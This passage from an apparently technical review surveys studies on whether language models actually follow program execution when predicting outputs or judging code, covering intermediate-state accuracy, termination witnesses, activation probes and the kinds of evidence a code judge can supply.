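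For outputs, a model passed a problem only if it was right on every version of the program and every test input. When GPT-5 answered directly, it scored 84.6% on outputs and 19.0% on intermediate values. With step-by-step reasoning, it scored 87.9% and 64.9%. Gao and colleagues call the gap between output and intermediate scores "superficial execution". The 19.0% is a doubtful measure of how well GPT-5 follows execution, because the older Claude 3.7 did far worse on outputs but scored 61.9% on intermediate values under the same direct prompt. The form of GPT-5's replies may explain part of the difference.

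A more useful question is whether models did better on the intermediate values when their outputs were right. Gao and colleagues also report the average product of the two scores. Dividing it by the output score gives the share of intermediate questions a model answered correctly on the problems where all its outputs were right. These are the results with step-by-step reasoning:

| Model | Problems with all outputs right | Intermediate values right on those problems | Intermediate values right on the other problems |
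|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 63% | 76% |
| Claude 4.5 | 68% | 64% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 52% | 64% | 65% |

A correct output did not indicate that the model knew the intermediate values. Either the models found the outputs without tracking those values, or some of the questions about those values were flawed. There is some evidence for the second explanation. With step-by-step reasoning, seven of the eight models scored between 63% and 68% on intermediate values, although their output scores ranged from 34% to 88%. Language models wrote the questions, and people then checked them. One sample question in the instructions for writing them is about a running total after the program stops partway through the row `[10, -1, 5]`. The listed answer is 16 because earlier rows had added 6, but the question mentions only this row, which alone would give 10.

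In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) avoided ambiguous questions by having the program print the state. They used 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. Each case had two inputs, one that led to a short run and one that led to a longer run. A model predicted the final output for both inputs and, for the longer run, the values of chosen variables inside a loop and just after it. In one case, the loop runs 5 times in the short run and 1,002 times in the longer one.

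| Model | Output, short run | Output, long run | State inside loop | State after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |

All four models in the table used a high level of reasoning. With reasoning at its minimum, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.2% on short outputs and 7.8% on states inside a loop.

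Chen and colleagues report totals instead of a case-by-case comparison, so we can only calculate limits on how often a model gave the right output but the wrong state. GPT-5.6 Sol got the long output right in 308 cases and the state after the loop right in 254, so it gave a right output and a wrong state in between 54 and 146 cases. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the minimum is 125 cases, or 31%.

These disagreements don't prove that the models guessed the outputs. A model may have to get several values right to predict a state, while the output may be one number. A model can also recognise an algorithm and calculate its result with a formula. This can be sound, just as a proof with a loop invariant can establish a result without simulating every pass. A wrong state counts most against a verdict when the judge's argument depends on that state.

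In a small additional test, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a checked invariant for each of 12 difficult programs. This is close to the missing experiment with verified state descriptions, although the task was to predict outputs rather than judge correctness. In three attempts per program, the model was right 26 times out of 36 with the invariant and 24 times without it. When it also had to write out its reasoning, it was right 24 times with or without the invariant. Twelve programs are too few to rule out a benefit, but there is no sign of a large one.

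### Right steps with a wrong answer

The opposite mismatch also occurs. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) asked four reasoning models to predict what 427 Python programs would do on 12 inputs each. Accuracy ranged from 85 to 98%, depending on the model and the kind of input. The researchers read the reasoning behind the wrong predictions and sorted about 1,400 errors on valid inputs into nine classes.

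Almost half of the cases (670) were computation errors. In another 116 (8%), the model followed the program correctly but misreported the result. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash worked out the string "aaayyyaba" and then wrote "aaayyyaab". A judge that made this kind of mistake could reason correctly and still give a wrong verdict.

Other errors came from misreading the code. Claude Sonnet 4 treated `range(-11, 0, -1)` as counting up from −11 to −1, but the range is empty, so the loop never runs. Abdollahi and colleagues examined only wrong outputs, so their study does not show how often a model makes such a mistake and still gets the right output.

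They also showed why a written record of the states is useful. For 439 computation errors, they ran the miscalculated expression in Python, gave the model the right value, and had it continue. This left 181 errors, a reduction of almost 59%. They had already located each mistake by hand, so this is an upper estimate of what an automatic calculator would achieve.

### Termination verdicts without valid proofs

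For programs that can run forever, a computer can check a model's reason as well as its verdict. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* required a model that predicted an endless run to supply a witness, which is a graph of program states containing a cycle that the program can follow forever. In one example, a variable i starts between −5 and 5, reaches 0 and then never changes. The verification tool UAutomizer checked whether each cycle was possible.

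GPT-5's F1 score for identifying programs that can run forever was 0.97, but only 41.4% of its correct verdicts came with a valid witness. The other models did no better:

| Model | F1 for endless runs | Correct verdicts with a valid witness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.97 | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.96 | 40.7% |
| CWM | 0.80 | 30.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.78 | 24.8% |

Badly formed graphs explain few of the failures. None of GPT-5's graphs were badly formed, and only about 5% of Claude's were. Still, a model that produced an invalid witness may have understood why the loop never ends and made a mistake while translating this into an unfamiliar kind of graph. The researchers therefore also tried a simpler form of evidence, a condition describing the inputs on which the program runs forever.

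The competition's rules don't require a proof when a program always terminates. A model can therefore earn full credit for that verdict without showing that the program terminates on every input, which is often the harder part.

### Signals inside the model

Researchers can also examine the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading the program, instead of its explanation. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), Campos, Klassert and Ulges had two open models write solutions to programming problems and judge them with a single "Yes" or "No". They trained simple classifiers on the activations from just before the verdict to predict whether that verdict would be correct.

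One classifier used all the activations at one layer of the model, and another used only a small part that controlled the verdict. To find this part, the researchers copied activations from the model's run on one program into its run on another and looked for the part that made the model give the first program's verdict on the second.

Each signal's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct verdict above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. "Confidence" in this table is the probability the model assigned to its own verdict.

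| Model and signal | Same language | New language | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, confidence | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, all activations | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, controlling part | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| gpt-oss-20b, confidence | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| gpt-oss-20b, all activations | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
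| gpt-oss-20b, controlling part | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

A classifier trained on the model's activations outperformed the model's stated confidence on familiar data and, by a smaller margin, on the same kind of problem in a new programming language. It had no reliable advantage on a new collection of problems, so a team that trained one on contest programs could not assume that it would work on practical code.

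Much of the signal also came from the problem rather than the program. In a related test, classifiers predicted whether a program was correct. For Qwen3-Coder, a classifier using activations from before the model had written any code scored 0.89, the same as one using activations from when it judged the finished program. It had apparently learned which problems the model tends to fail. When Campos and colleagues compared programs for the same problem in a new language, every method scored between 0.58 and 0.64. These signals could help a team decide which problems need more testing, but they are poor evidence that a model followed a particular program's execution.

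### Evidence to collect with a verdict

For a rejection, the most useful evidence is a failing input that somebody can run. The judge should give a valid input, the required output, and the output that the program will produce. The prediction of the program's output matters because a judge can find a failing input by luck. Many lists that end in a long run make `longest_run` fail, but a judge normally has to follow the faulty code to predict that `[5, 7, 7, 7]` gives 1. Checking the predicted output would also expose the error in the explanation of the digit counter, which described an endless loop as one that stops too early.

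The expected output has to come from the requirement or a trusted program, because running the code shows only what it does. In one test, Gemini 3.7 Flash overlooked an extra force in a wave simulation and accepted the faulty code after a numerical check that did not test for such a force. For many programs in CoCoClaNeL, researchers could run the judge's input on both the faulty program and its author's corrected version to confirm that only the faulty one fails. They could use the contest's own checker where several answers are valid.

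The judge should also name the faulty line, which helps a programmer more than an input alone. Scoring this is harder because a bug can have several repairs. In `longest_run`, a programmer could compare `run` with `best` once more after the loop, or each time `run` increases. Comparing the judge's repair with the author's edit would mark one of these as wrong, so it is fairer to apply the judge's repair and run the tests.

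When the judge accepts a program, it has no failing input to offer as evidence. After the verdict, researchers can instead choose an input and a point in the code, ask the judge for the program's state there, and compare its answer with a real execution. A wrong answer casts doubt on the judge's reasoning, but a right one covers only that execution. A statement about every execution is better evidence. For `longest_run`, the judge might state that after each pass through the loop, `run` is the length of the run ending at `xs[i]`. Software can check this statement in the same way as a state description.

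This evidence needs to be in a form that software can read. Templates that require a trace for each test collect similar claims, but in prose that only a person or another model can check. Hu and colleagues instead have the model list each operation that reserves, releases or uses memory, along with the resulting state. Ordinary software then checks most entries against the code, and a language model checks those that depend on meaning. In the `cache_remove` example, the record contains the false claim that the call releases the entry, so a checker can find the mistake even though the verdict is right.
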